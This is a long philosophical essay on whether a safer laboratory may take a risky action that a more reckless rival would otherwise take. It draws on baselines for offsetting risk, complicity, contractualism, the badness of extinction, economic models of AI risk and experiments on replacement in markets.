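Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a person can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with another act that reduces risk. Their cases concern motorboats on a river. One trip releases enough toxin to cause, in expectation, one death from cancer among the people downstream. A boater who also runs an extractor, which takes the same amount of toxin out of the water, leaves those people in no more danger than before. Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, sets out the baselines that Barry and Cullity use to judge such combinations:

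- The *standard baseline* is what would happen without the agent's acts. The boater with the extractor passes, because the water is no more toxic than if he had stayed at home.
- The *moralized baseline* is what would happen if the agent only met the obligations he has anyway. If the people downstream have paid the boater to run the extractor, he already owes them that and can't use it to make up for his boating.
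- The *attributional baseline* also leaves out any risk from other people that the agent's acts prevent. Suppose the boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip and then goes boating himself. The water is no more toxic than it would have been, but on this baseline the comparison is with a river that has neither boat on it.

Barry and Cullity hold that, as far as risk is concerned, the combination is permissible only if it imposes no excessive risk when measured against any of these baselines. The boater who buys off Ned imposes excessive risk on the third baseline, because stopping Ned does not count in his favor.

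To apply the moralized baseline to the fourth laboratory, suppose that it manages the accelerator and has promised the public to keep every other laboratory's dangerous experiments off it. The promise obliges it to turn the fifth laboratory away. In percentage points, its own experiment then adds the following:

| Baseline | No one else wants the slot | Rival with a 2% risk | Rival with a 5% risk |
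|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1.88 | 0 | −2.82 |
| Moralized, given the promise | +1.88 | +1.88 | +1.88 |
| Attributional | +1.88 | +1.88 | +1.88 |

Every baseline includes the other three laboratories' experiments, because taking the slot doesn't prevent them. If there were no promise and no other obligation to reduce the risk, the moralized baseline would give the same results as the standard one.

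On the standard baseline, the laboratory that keeps out a 5% rival protects everyone, but on the attributional baseline it imposes the same 1.88 points as it would without a rival. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey notes that Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that preventing someone else's risky act might be justified if it is necessary to reduce the overall risk. But he finds that their formal requirement makes no allowance for this, and that in a later case they judge such a reduction insufficient.

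Berkey thinks they are right about Ned. If there were no extractors, nobody could permissibly go boating, and the boater would be using Ned's wrongful plan to gain a permission that no one else has. But he thinks the attributional baseline is too strict when extractors exist. Suppose the boater has $100 to spend and will go boating either way. He can extract all 100 units of toxin that his boat releases, while Ned also goes boating and adds another 100. Or he can pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend the other $50 on extracting 50 units. The second plan leaves 50 fewer units in the river at the same cost to the boater, yet on the attributional baseline only the first is permissible.

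Berkey proposes that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to extract all his own toxin, and must spend it in whatever way best protects the people downstream. Applied to the accelerator, this would rule out simply replacing an equally dangerous rival unless the laboratory could remove its own 2% risk of extinction, and there is no obvious way to do that.

Hill makes the opposite objection, that the baselines permit too much. He imagines someone who fires recklessly beside a crowd, just to see how a new gun works. The gun also has a switch that dissolves bullets fired by other people, and for each person he kills, it saves another. No more people die than if he had stayed away, so his act is permissible on the standard baseline. It is also permissible on the attributional baseline, because the other shooters have already fired and he hasn't prevented any of their acts. On the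 moralized baseline, he acts wrongly only if he had a duty to flip the switch anyway. But if flipping an easy switch is a duty, so is running an easy extractor, and then the boater with the extractor also acts wrongly on that baseline. Hill concludes that both men act wrongly, because each takes a serious risk with other people's lives for a trivial pleasure he could easily have had another way. Each should simply have flipped the switch.

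His objection raises the question of whether the fourth laboratory could take the slot and leave it empty. That would keep the careless laboratory out and hold the total risk at 5.9%, compared with 7.8% if the fourth laboratory ran its experiment. If it could do this with little sacrifice, running the experiment would add no protection beyond that of holding the slot.

### Can other people's wrongdoing count as weather?

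The standard baseline treats the fifth laboratory's plans as part of the circumstances, as it would a storm. Williams objects to treating people this way. In his example, if Jim refuses to shoot and the captain says "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying, because he and Pedro still choose to kill. The deaths may be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but Jim has not made Pedro shoot. If the fourth laboratory gave up the slot, the fifth would likewise be responsible for its own experiment.

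This shows that the fifth laboratory would be to blame for what it did, but not that the fourth should ignore what the fifth will do. People lock their doors because they expect burglars, and nobody thinks it wrong to plan around burglars as one plans around the weather. Suppose there is no fifth laboratory, but lightning is certain to set off the accelerator unless someone is using it, with a 5% risk of killing everyone. The attributional baseline leaves out only the risks that other people impose, so the fourth laboratory would now get credit for preventing the accident. Yet everyone on Earth would be as safe as if it had taken the slot from a careless rival. Someone who cares about the people in danger will find it hard to explain why using the accelerator is permissible when it prevents the lightning accident but not when it keeps out the rival.

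An agent can't treat its own future wrongdoing as a fixed fact, though. Suppose the fourth laboratory said it had to run the experiment now, at a risk of 2%, because otherwise it would run it carelessly next year, at a risk of 5%. The obvious reply is that it should do neither. The same reply applies if the fourth laboratory owns the fifth, or could stop it with a telephone call. An agent can treat other people's conduct as fixed only to the extent that it can't permissibly change it, and a laboratory that has never tried to change its rival's plans doesn't know how much it could change them.

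Berkey points out that one person's plan to do wrong can sometimes permit others to do what would otherwise be wrong. If one man is about to murder another, a third person may injure the attacker to stop him. But the justification there comes from the intended victim's interests, not the defender's. The boater who replaces Ned gets a boat trip and does nothing for the people downstream. A laboratory that replaces a more dangerous rival protects people and also gets results and prestige. One way to tell which of these is its main reason is to ask whether it would still want to take the rival's place if it had to publish everything under the rival's name.

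### Joining a wrongful enterprise

George would also be joining other people in developing weapons. On Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, a person who intentionally takes part in a group's action is accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference his own part makes. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that one crew's bombs made little difference. Similarly, George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons, even if the keener chemist would have developed them faster.

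The staff of a single laboratory form such a group, but rival laboratories don't. A physicist at the fourth laboratory who says that anyone could have done her calculations therefore has no better excuse than a member of a bomber crew. She shares responsibility for an experiment with a 2% chance of killing everyone, but not for the combined 5.88% risk from the three laboratories she has nothing to do with.

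In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that contributing to someone else's wrongdoing always counts against an act, but that the act can still be right on balance. Whether it is right depends on factors such as how bad the main wrong is, how much the person contributes, how freely and knowingly she does so, and whether she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. One of their main cases is the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and used the aid for their own ends. Some aid organisations left, while others stayed and kept refugees alive but also helped the killers. On Lepora and Goodin's view, an aid worker could admit her complicity and still be right to stay.

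George is harder to defend in this way. The aid worker gives the victims something they badly need, while George would only do the harmful work more slowly. Poverty makes his choice less free, and he doesn't share the laboratory's purpose, so people should probably blame him less, but these facts come closer to excusing his choice than to justifying it.

Suppose a safety engineer joins the careless fifth laboratory, which has already taken the slot, and can reduce the risk of its experiment from 5% to 3%. If her work doesn't help the laboratory in other ways, the total risk falls from 10.6% to 8.7%. She is complicit in an experiment that should not happen, but she seems right to join, provided the laboratory listens to her, would not have given up the experiment without her, and doesn't find it easier to raise money for a second one because of her reputation. She would have to be willing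 to leave if any of this changed.

The fourth laboratory can't defend itself in quite the same way. If it runs its own experiment, it is itself endangering everyone, rather than contributing to someone else's wrong in order to limit it. It needs a reason why endangering everyone is permissible.

### When the same people are endangered and protected

Normally, a person may not endanger some people to stop someone else from endangering others. Nobody may play Russian roulette on one sleeping neighbour to stop another man from playing it on two. The first neighbour could fairly object that he shouldn't have to risk his life to protect the other two. Barry and Cullity make a similar point about two boaters in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* Meg runs her extractor in the river where she goes boating. Greg runs his in a different river, so his boating makes one town less safe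 while his extractor makes another safer, and it isn't clear how the second town's gain could justify the first town's loss.

A safer laboratory that replaces a careless one is more like Meg. If the fifth laboratory would certainly take the slot otherwise, with a 5% risk, the fourth raises each person's chance of surviving all four experiments from 89.4% to 92.2%. The fourth still has about a 1.8% chance of killing everyone when they would otherwise have lived, but it has a 4.6% chance of saving everyone from the fifth. The same people have both chances, so nobody bears a risk for somebody else's benefit, and nobody seems to have the complaint that the one neighbour could make.

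Frances Kamm's *principle of secondary permissibility* also concerns cases where an act is better for the person it affects. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander may permissibly turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The bystander could instead push that man into the trolley's path, which would stop it, and the man would lose only a leg. Normally it would be wrong to use a person as an obstacle. Kamm's principle permits it here because the bystander could permissibly turn the trolley, and otherwise would, and that would be worse for the same man.

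The principle doesn't directly cover the fourth laboratory. The bystander replaces a permissible act of his own, while the laboratory replaces someone else's act, which is probably wrong. Without the restriction to permissible acts, a thug could break a man's legs and plead that he would otherwise have killed him. But the thug could drop his plan, whereas the fourth laboratory may have no permissible way to stop the fifth. It seems reasonable to extend the principle to dangers that the agent can't otherwise prevent. That would also help explain why Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot. Pedro was going to kill all twenty captives, so before Jim picks one, accepting the offer gives each a 95% chance of living.

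The captives beg Jim to shoot, but nobody has asked the fourth laboratory to run its experiment. The laboratory can't infer hypothetical consent from the fact that even cautious people would prefer a 2% experiment to a 5% one, because most people would prefer neither. Suppose a burglar takes half the valuables from a house and locks the door behind him, which keeps out a second burglar who would have taken everything. The owner is better off than he would have been, but he can still object that the first burglar could have locked the door without taking anything.

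The laboratory can answer that question only if it would lose the slot by not running the experiment, perhaps because the accelerator's operators give unused slots to the next in line. In that case, I think most of the complaint disappears because everyone is safer.

 

It removes less if the two experiments would happen at different times. If the fifth laboratory could not use the slot for another twenty years, many people now alive would have died of other causes by then. If the fourth laboratory ran its experiment today, it would expose them to a 2% risk to spare others a 5% risk later, so its position would be closer to Greg's than to Meg's. Everyone else would face the danger twenty years sooner, which also matters to those who want to live through those years.

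### Anyone can believe they are safer

Like the rule consequentialist, a deontologist who makes an exception for safer laboratories has to account for every laboratory that believes it qualifies. Barry and Cullity offer a partial answer, because they measure risk by the probabilities that are rational given the evidence one can reasonably require the agent to know about, not by what the agent believes. On that standard, a man who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if he is sure he will miss. Likewise, a laboratory that sincerely but carelessly put its own risk at 2% would have no justification, though it might have an excuse if the mistake was understandable.

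Even careful laboratories make mistakes, and the ones that go ahead will tend to be the ones that have made them. Suppose any of twenty laboratories could run the experiment, the true risk is 5% whichever one does, and none would run it if it knew this. Each has an independent one in ten chance of misreading its evidence, so that it puts its own risk at 2% and believes a careless rival is about to take the slot. The chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead is then 88%. Since there was no such rival, that laboratory adds 4.7 percentage points to the total risk while believing it is protecting everyone.

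A laboratory that really is safer can also mislead others by its example. Williams observes that if an act is right but sets a bad precedent, the people who follow it must have failed to notice that their situation is relevantly different. He doesn't think this matters much for George, who is too obscure for anyone to copy. But a laboratory's competitors are likely to watch it closely, and each could easily believe that the same defence applied to itself.

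A deontologist could accept the exception but require that someone who gains nothing from the experiment check both the laboratory's own risk and its claims about the rival. George at least hears about his rival from an older colleague who knows of both men, but the fourth laboratory has only its own estimates.

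## Is a risk of killing everyone worse than the same risk spread out?

Suppose no one else is running experiments, and the fourth laboratory is considering two of its own. One has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people and otherwise harms nobody. The other is certain to kill 160 million people, picked at random from the whole world. Either way, the expected number of deaths is 160 million and each person's chance of dying is 2%. The two experiments are equally bad according to a consequentialist who converts a risk of extinction into expected deaths, and according to a deontologist who weights a duty by probability.

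It isn't obvious that they are. The extinction gamble will probably kill no one, while the other experiment would kill about twice as many people as the Second World War. But 7.84 billion people would survive that, and humanity would carry on.

### What could each person object to?

*Contractualism* is the view that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's. Each person objects on her own behalf, and different people's objections don't add up. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann however many other people there are, because none of them has an objection as strong as hers.

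This is harder to apply when no one knows who will suffer. *Ex ante* contractualists measure an objection by the person's prospects beforehand, so an objection to a 2% risk of death is 2% as strong as an objection to certain death. *Ex post* contractualists measure it by what eventually happens to people, even if nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version. In one of his cases, which Rüger discusses, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another leaves each child with a 0.1% chance of dying and no other ill effects. About a thousand children will die if they all get the risky vaccine, and a child who dies has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg, so an ex post contractualist has to choose the vaccine that paralyses.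 Frick asks what one would choose for a single child. On Rüger's figures, a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, so the risky vaccine is worth 9.99. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for every other child.

For an ex ante contractualist, the laboratory's two experiments are equally objectionable, since everyone has the same 2% risk in each. A modest benefit to everyone could outweigh that risk. If a person has 40 years left to live, a 2% chance of immediate death is in her interest if she otherwise gains ten months of life. A child with 70 years left would need about 17 months. If there were no safer way to give people two more years, it would therefore be acceptable, at least on this view, to take a 2% risk of extinction that otherwise gave everyone those years, or to run an experiment that killed 160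 million people at random and gave them to the rest.

Rüger rejects ex ante contractualism because of cases like this. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at the one weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets, though the hostages will be disfigured. Disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist would save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box (an expected value of 9.62 rather than 9.52). An ex ante contractualist then has to let Zeta die, although the only difference is what people can see. Rüger thinks this lets many small benefits outweigh one death, which contractualism was supposed to rule out.

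His objection applies to the 160 million deaths, where some people would die in exchange for extra years of life for others. It has much less force against the extinction gamble, because everyone shares the same fate. If the gamble fails, nobody survives to benefit from anyone else's death. Consent aside, the laboratory is choosing for everyone much as one would choose for a single child, and Frick's argument is most persuasive in that kind of case.

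An ex post contractualist knows that the 160 million deaths will leave some people with the strongest possible objection, while the gamble has a 98% chance of leaving nobody with one. If she takes that chance into account, she should find the gamble *less* objectionable. If she ignores it and treats every possible death as certain, she will have to reject almost everything people do. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues that ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante contractualism may be hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That would probably also make the 160 million deaths worse than the gamble, since the risks are equal in both cases but only the 160 million deaths are certain.

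So contractualists have little reason to think the extinction gamble is worse, and ex ante contractualism may even be too permissive about it. Suppose the gamble would cure a patient who will otherwise die today, giving her 30 more years. Her expected gain is 29.4 years, while a child with 70 years left loses only 1.4 in expectation. Contractualists don't add up different people's objections, so the patient's claim outweighs those of eight billion people. A contractualist could reply that the laboratory's duty not to kill is stronger than its duty to save, but it would have to be more than 21 times as strong. I find it hard to believe that the number of people at risk doesn't matter.

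### Is it worse if the deaths come together?

Many people think one disaster that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one person each. This preference, called *catastrophe aversion*, would make the extinction gamble worse than the 160 million deaths. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for sharing risks equally.

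Suppose that one of two people is certain to die while the other is safe. It seems fairer if each has an independent 50% chance of dying instead. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both live and a 25% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers the equal risks accepts a chance of two deaths in return for the same chance of none, which makes sense only if two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. More generally, let *L*(1) and *L*(2) be the badness of one death and of two. If the two people have independent risks *p* and *q*, then:

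expected badness = (*p* + *q*)*L*(1) + *pq*[*L*(2) − 2*L*(1)]

Making the risks more equal without changing their sum increases *pq*. That is an improvement only if the expression in square brackets is negative, so that *L*(2) is less than twice *L*(1). Someone averse to catastrophes thinks *L*(2) is more than twice *L*(1), so she can't also prefer equal risks if she judges outcomes only by the number of deaths.

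If each extra death matters less than the one before, eight billion deaths are less than fifty times as bad as 160 million, so a one-in-fifty risk of killing everyone is better than 160 million certain deaths. Under catastrophe aversion, each extra death matters more, and the gamble is worse. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent risk of 1/*N* for each person, and found that a majority preferred the certain death. In a large population, the independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies, but also a 26% chance of two or more deaths.

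Fairness does little to decide between the laboratory's experiments, because each gives everyone the same 2% risk. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes this ex ante equity from ex post equity, which concerns who actually dies. The gamble is perfectly equal ex post, since either everybody lives or everybody dies. But this is a weak reason to prefer it, because killing the 7.84 billion survivors of the other experiment would make that outcome equal too.

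The usual practical reasons for catastrophe aversion don't support treating the extinction gamble as worse either. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, wipe out whole villages and leave survivors grieving and destitute. The 160 million deaths would have all these effects, but a sudden extinction would leave no survivors to suffer. If the extinction gamble is worse, it is probably because of what would have come afterwards.

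### What only extinction destroys

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expects most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for at least another billion years. Parfit thinks people who care about total happiness can agree with him, and so can people who care more about science, the arts and moral progress.

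On the first of these grounds, even one percentage point of extinction risk matters a great deal. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with a steady population of eight billion and lives of 80 years, there would be 100 trillion future people. Each extra point of risk then means an expected loss of a trillion future lives, as well as 80 million present ones. The 160 million deaths would hardly change the number of future people if the population recovered, so on these figures the 2% gamble is more than ten thousand times worse.

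This argument is weaker if humanity is already in great danger. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) reports David Thorstad's view that advocates of reducing existential risk should stop arguing that it is already high. A persistently high risk shortens the future humanity can expect. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, people who survive this century can expect 99 more centuries on average, but if it is 20%, they can expect only four. An extra percentage point of risk today therefore removes about a twenty-fifth as much expected future at 20% as it does at 1%.

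This gives the fourth laboratory a second reason to cite the danger from others. That danger slightly reduces the risk that the laboratory adds, and it may also reduce how much future there is to lose. But the second reason holds only if the danger will last for centuries. If it will end with the other three experiments, the long future is still at stake.

Some philosophers deny that the loss of future people matters in this way. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four contractualist objections to extinction: that it prevents future people from existing, that it ends rational life and civilisation, that people die early or in pain, and that they suffer psychologically. She accepts only the last two. She argues that a person who never exists can't reject a principle, and that the end of civilisation matters only through its effects on people.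 It seems to follow that nobody would act wrongly if everyone freely chose not to have children and no one suffered as a result.

On this account, an extra percentage point of risk matters only for its effects on people alive now. A contractualist would consider each person's objection to a 1% chance of dying. A consequentialist who agrees that merely possible people have no complaint would instead count 80 million expected deaths. Both would also have to count grief, which only survivors can feel, so the 160 million deaths would be somewhat worse than the extinction gamble.

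Parfit's *non-identity problem* makes it difficult to rely on complaints alone. A policy that uses up the world's resources will change when people meet and have children, so the people who later live in poverty would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off, but it still seems wrong. Someone who agrees with Parfit that outcomes can be worse without being worse for anyone has no general reason to ignore the loss of future generations. She may still doubt that a trillion possible lives count for as much as a trillion actual ones. On the figures above, the possible lives would outweigh the 80 million present deaths even if each counted for only a thousandth as much.

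### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Expected value gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, but many people are more cautious than that. In Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* theory, a cautious person can treat the chance of the better outcome as smaller than it is, for example by squaring it. A 98% chance of survival then counts as about 96%, which makes a 2% chance of killing everyone as bad as about 317 million certain deaths. Caution can therefore make a risk of killing everyone worse than the same risk spread out, even if future people don't count. This requires caution about the total number of deaths, since someone who considers only her own survival faces the same 2% risk in both cases.

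Once future people count, caution can have the opposite effect. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that a long future might be happy or miserable. Suppose it has a 70% chance of being worth +100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. But a cautious person who squares the 70%, treating it as 49%, would value survival at −2, slightly worse than extinction. If the fourth laboratory accepted this reasoning, it could present its 2% risk as an advantage.

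Pettigrew argues that a decision should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, with more weight for the more cautious. He gives the example of a lead hiker deciding whether to climb on in bad weather for a view. She can't consult the others on her rope, but knows that some are cautious enough to want to go down. Most people would agree that she should turn back. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew expects many readers to respond to the argument for hastening extinction by concluding that something is wrong with the moral theory behind it, and he remains agnostic himself.

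Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the hiker case more simply, with a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to others who haven't consented. This duty also lets a surgeon operate on a consenting patient whose attitude to risk is unknown, which Pettigrew's view seems to forbid. They claim only that the duty fits common intuitions better, not that it exists. If it does exist, it counts against the fourth laboratory however bold or cautious people are.

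They also doubt that people's risk attitudes show what is in their interest. Suppose one policy gives Ann a small benefit for certain and Bob a 1% chance of a large one. Another gives Ann a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing, while Bob gets a 2% chance of the small one. Buchak's theory allows both to prefer the first policy. But the probabilities can be arranged so that the two policies have the same chances of producing each pattern of benefits and differ only in who gets which benefit. An impartial policymaker should then be indifferent between them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first policy is better for both people.

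It is even less clear how to consult future people, since a decision can affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one example, a couple can have a child now or a different child later. The first would grow up cautious but face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life. The second would love risk but have a safe, merely satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, the other would have been the better choice according to that child's attitude to risk.

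Even someone who is very cautious about a miserable future needn't welcome extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working directly against the possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If that reduces the chance of misery as much as adding to the risk of extinction would, it is better, because it replaces misery with a decent future rather than with no future. Attempts to bring about extinction could also fail and leave survivors in a much worse world. The fourth laboratory's experiment is at least supposed to kill everyone or no one, but it does nothing to make a long future happier.

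### How much risk could the benefits justify?

Economists have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and extra life more. In the model, it is best to stop using the technology when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% gain.

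When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by a number *γ*:

| *γ* | Consumption multiplied by | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, its cost is about 12% of consumption, and on all three assumptions it is best not to start. When *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite consumption has limited value, so it can't justify a large risk. But if the technology also halved death rates, the longer lives could justify a risk of around 25%, even with *γ* at 3.

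Population size doesn't affect these results, because every person both bears the risk and enjoys the growth. Jones's formula would also give the same answers if the technology permanently reduced the population by 1% a year instead of risking extinction, so it doesn't distinguish between the fourth laboratory's two experiments. Counting future generations doesn't change the answer either, because they would enjoy the higher consumption too. But this assumes that waiting wouldn't give them the same benefits more safely.

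In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers waiting, but only from the point of view of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and could expect 1,400 if it defeated ageing. Developing it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

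Bostrom's more detailed models show that these limits don't determine how much risk people should take. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, so he also lets additional years count for less. Waiting may also be better if the risk falls as safety research progresses. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. When the risk from the technology is small, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is no more than a few years, though it is longer for the young than for the old.

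Counting the interests of future generations would make a much longer delay worthwhile. If humanity could last a million years, a century's delay would take up only a ten-thousandth of that, and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by just over 0.01 percentage points. But almost no one alive today would live to see the benefits. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

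The fourth laboratory could use the same kind of calculation to argue that its benefits justify the risk it adds. But other people's recklessness then gives it no advantage. Let *U*₀ be the value of the future without the experiment's benefits, and *U*₁ its value with them. If the others leave humanity a survival chance of 1 − *P*, and the new experiment has an independent risk *q*, going ahead is better only if:

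(1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)*U*₁ > (1 − *P*)*U*₀

The factor 1 − *P* cancels, leaving (1 − *q*)*U*₁ > *U*₀. Danger from others reduces the harm the laboratory can expect to do, but it reduces the expected benefits in the same proportion, because only survivors can enjoy them. Unless the benefits arrive before the other dangers or help to prevent them, the laboratory has to justify its full stand-alone risk. The last of the four reckless actors would have to make the future more than five times as valuable, just as if it were acting alone, however little it adds to the total risk.

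## What do people judge when asked or tested?

Williams and Parfit test moral theories on imagined cases about chemists and gunmen, and rely mostly on their own reactions. Economists have tested the replacement claim with real money. They offered people a few euros in exchange for a mouse's life or a donation for vaccines, and varied whether refusing would prevent the harm. The choices in these experiments couldn't endanger humanity.

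People in such an experiment may not do what they think is right. Someone can take the money because another person would have taken it anyway, and still believe that taking it is wrong. To learn what participants believe, experimenters have to ask them as well as observe their choices, and only some did.

### Mice, markets and repetition

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% let the mouse die. Others bargained in a market over how to split €20, and a mouse died whenever a buyer and a seller agreed. In the market, 75.9% accepted a mouse's death for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

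Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a flaw in Falk and Szech's comparison. People who decided alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each accepted in any of them, which gave traders more chances to be counted as accepting a low price. Bartling and colleagues ran an experiment with 666 students in Zurich, who could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some students traded and others didn't, and within each group some had one round and others had ten. The original difference appeared again, but they attribute it to repetition, not to the market.

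Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that both contribute. Participants in Amsterdam could earn money by cancelling €1.50 donations to UNICEF for measles vaccine. In the first round, 49% of those deciding alone accepted €1.50 or less to cancel a donation, compared with 62% of traders, a difference that could be due to chance. Over four rounds, 59% of those deciding alone and 89% of traders did so at least once.

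This dispute is about markets in general and has little bearing on replacement, because in all of these markets each person could trade at most once, so refusing would often prevent a trade. The fourth laboratory is in that position if it has its own accelerator. A different kind of experiment is needed to test what people judge when a rival is waiting for the laboratory's slot.

### When refusing probably saves nobody

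Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put 128 people into groups of eight, each group with eight mice. Group members chose at the same time between €10 and nothing. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of that group's mice died. Another 124 people decided alone about one mouse each. A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups than alone, and all the groups' mice died.

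This design comes closer than the others to testing the absolute framing against the marginal one. Taking the money in a group is enough to kill eight mice, while taking it alone kills one. Under the absolute framing, which ignores what others do, the group member's choice is eight times as harmful as the lone one. Under the marginal framing it is probably much less harmful, because at least one of the other seven is likely to take the money anyway. Participants' choices fit the marginal framing.

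The participants weren't necessarily making excuses. If each of the other seven is as likely to take the money as the people who decided alone in 2013, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.541⁷, about 1.4%. Refusing then costs €10 and saves about 0.11 mice on average, or roughly €92 per mouse. A participant who would give up €10 to save one mouse, but not €92, would refuse the money when alone and take it in a group. Falk and colleagues accept that their result can be understood this way, as a higher price for acting morally.

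In a second experiment, people could take €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Again, more people took the money when deciding in groups than when deciding alone. When they repeated the choice, those in groups became more selfish on average, but those deciding alone did not. In some groups, members chose one after another, and once one had taken the money, hardly anyone after them donated.

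Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved people to predict the choices, to check whether participants had exaggerated other people's selfishness to make themselves feel better. The two groups' predictions were very similar, so those who took the money seem to have had a fairly realistic idea of how little a refusal would achieve.

### A market where anyone can step in

Ziegler and colleagues studied replacement using a market with five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation and gave the two traders money to share, which fell from €3.80 for the first trades to €0.20 for the last. In two versions, each person could make only a fifth of the possible trades, so anyone who held back reduced the number that could take place. In the third version, each person could make all of them, so the others could make any trade that one person declined. Each version had 100 participants.

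| Limit for each trader | Share of possible trades made | Share of traders who attempted the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 trades | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 of 15 trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit (15 trades) | 99% | 83% |

Without limits, people traded as much as if they cared nothing about the vaccines. Before the market opened, the experimenters had measured how much money each person wanted to cancel a donation. Even among those who wanted more than the typical participant, 72% attempted the €0.20 trades, so the result wasn't due to just a few unscrupulous people. When Ziegler and colleagues formed markets only of people with moderate scruples, 99.8% of the possible trades still took place.

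The experimenters also changed what people expected of each other. Before one of the last trades, they told some participants that many people in an earlier session had tried to trade at that point, and told others that nobody had. The first group expected about 7.3 of the nine other traders to try, and the second about 3.6. Of those who had the first chance to make an offer, 70% made one in the first group and 44% in the second. Expecting others to act therefore makes people more likely to act.

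But they might be copying the others instead of working out whether refusing would matter. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, studied much larger markets of about 300 buyers and 300 sellers from the general population of Germany, where every trade cost UNICEF an €18 donation. Most people refused to trade. In one version, participants could choose to stay out only if a certain share of the others did, and a significant number took this option. Riehm and colleagues think these people were unsure whether trading was acceptable and relied on what others did to decide.

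The two motives would lead the fourth laboratory to act differently. If it reasons from replacement, it will go ahead only if a rival would otherwise take its slot. If it copies others, it will go ahead because three laboratories already have, even if it has its own accelerator and adds nearly its full 2% to the danger.

### What people do and what they call right

After the markets closed, Ziegler and colleagues asked participants how socially appropriate it was to accept €1 at the cost of a €1.50 donation. On average they rated it close to "somewhat inappropriate". The ratings were much the same whether or not the market had allowed others to step in, although conduct had differed a great deal between markets. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that people still endorsed the norm but stopped following it.

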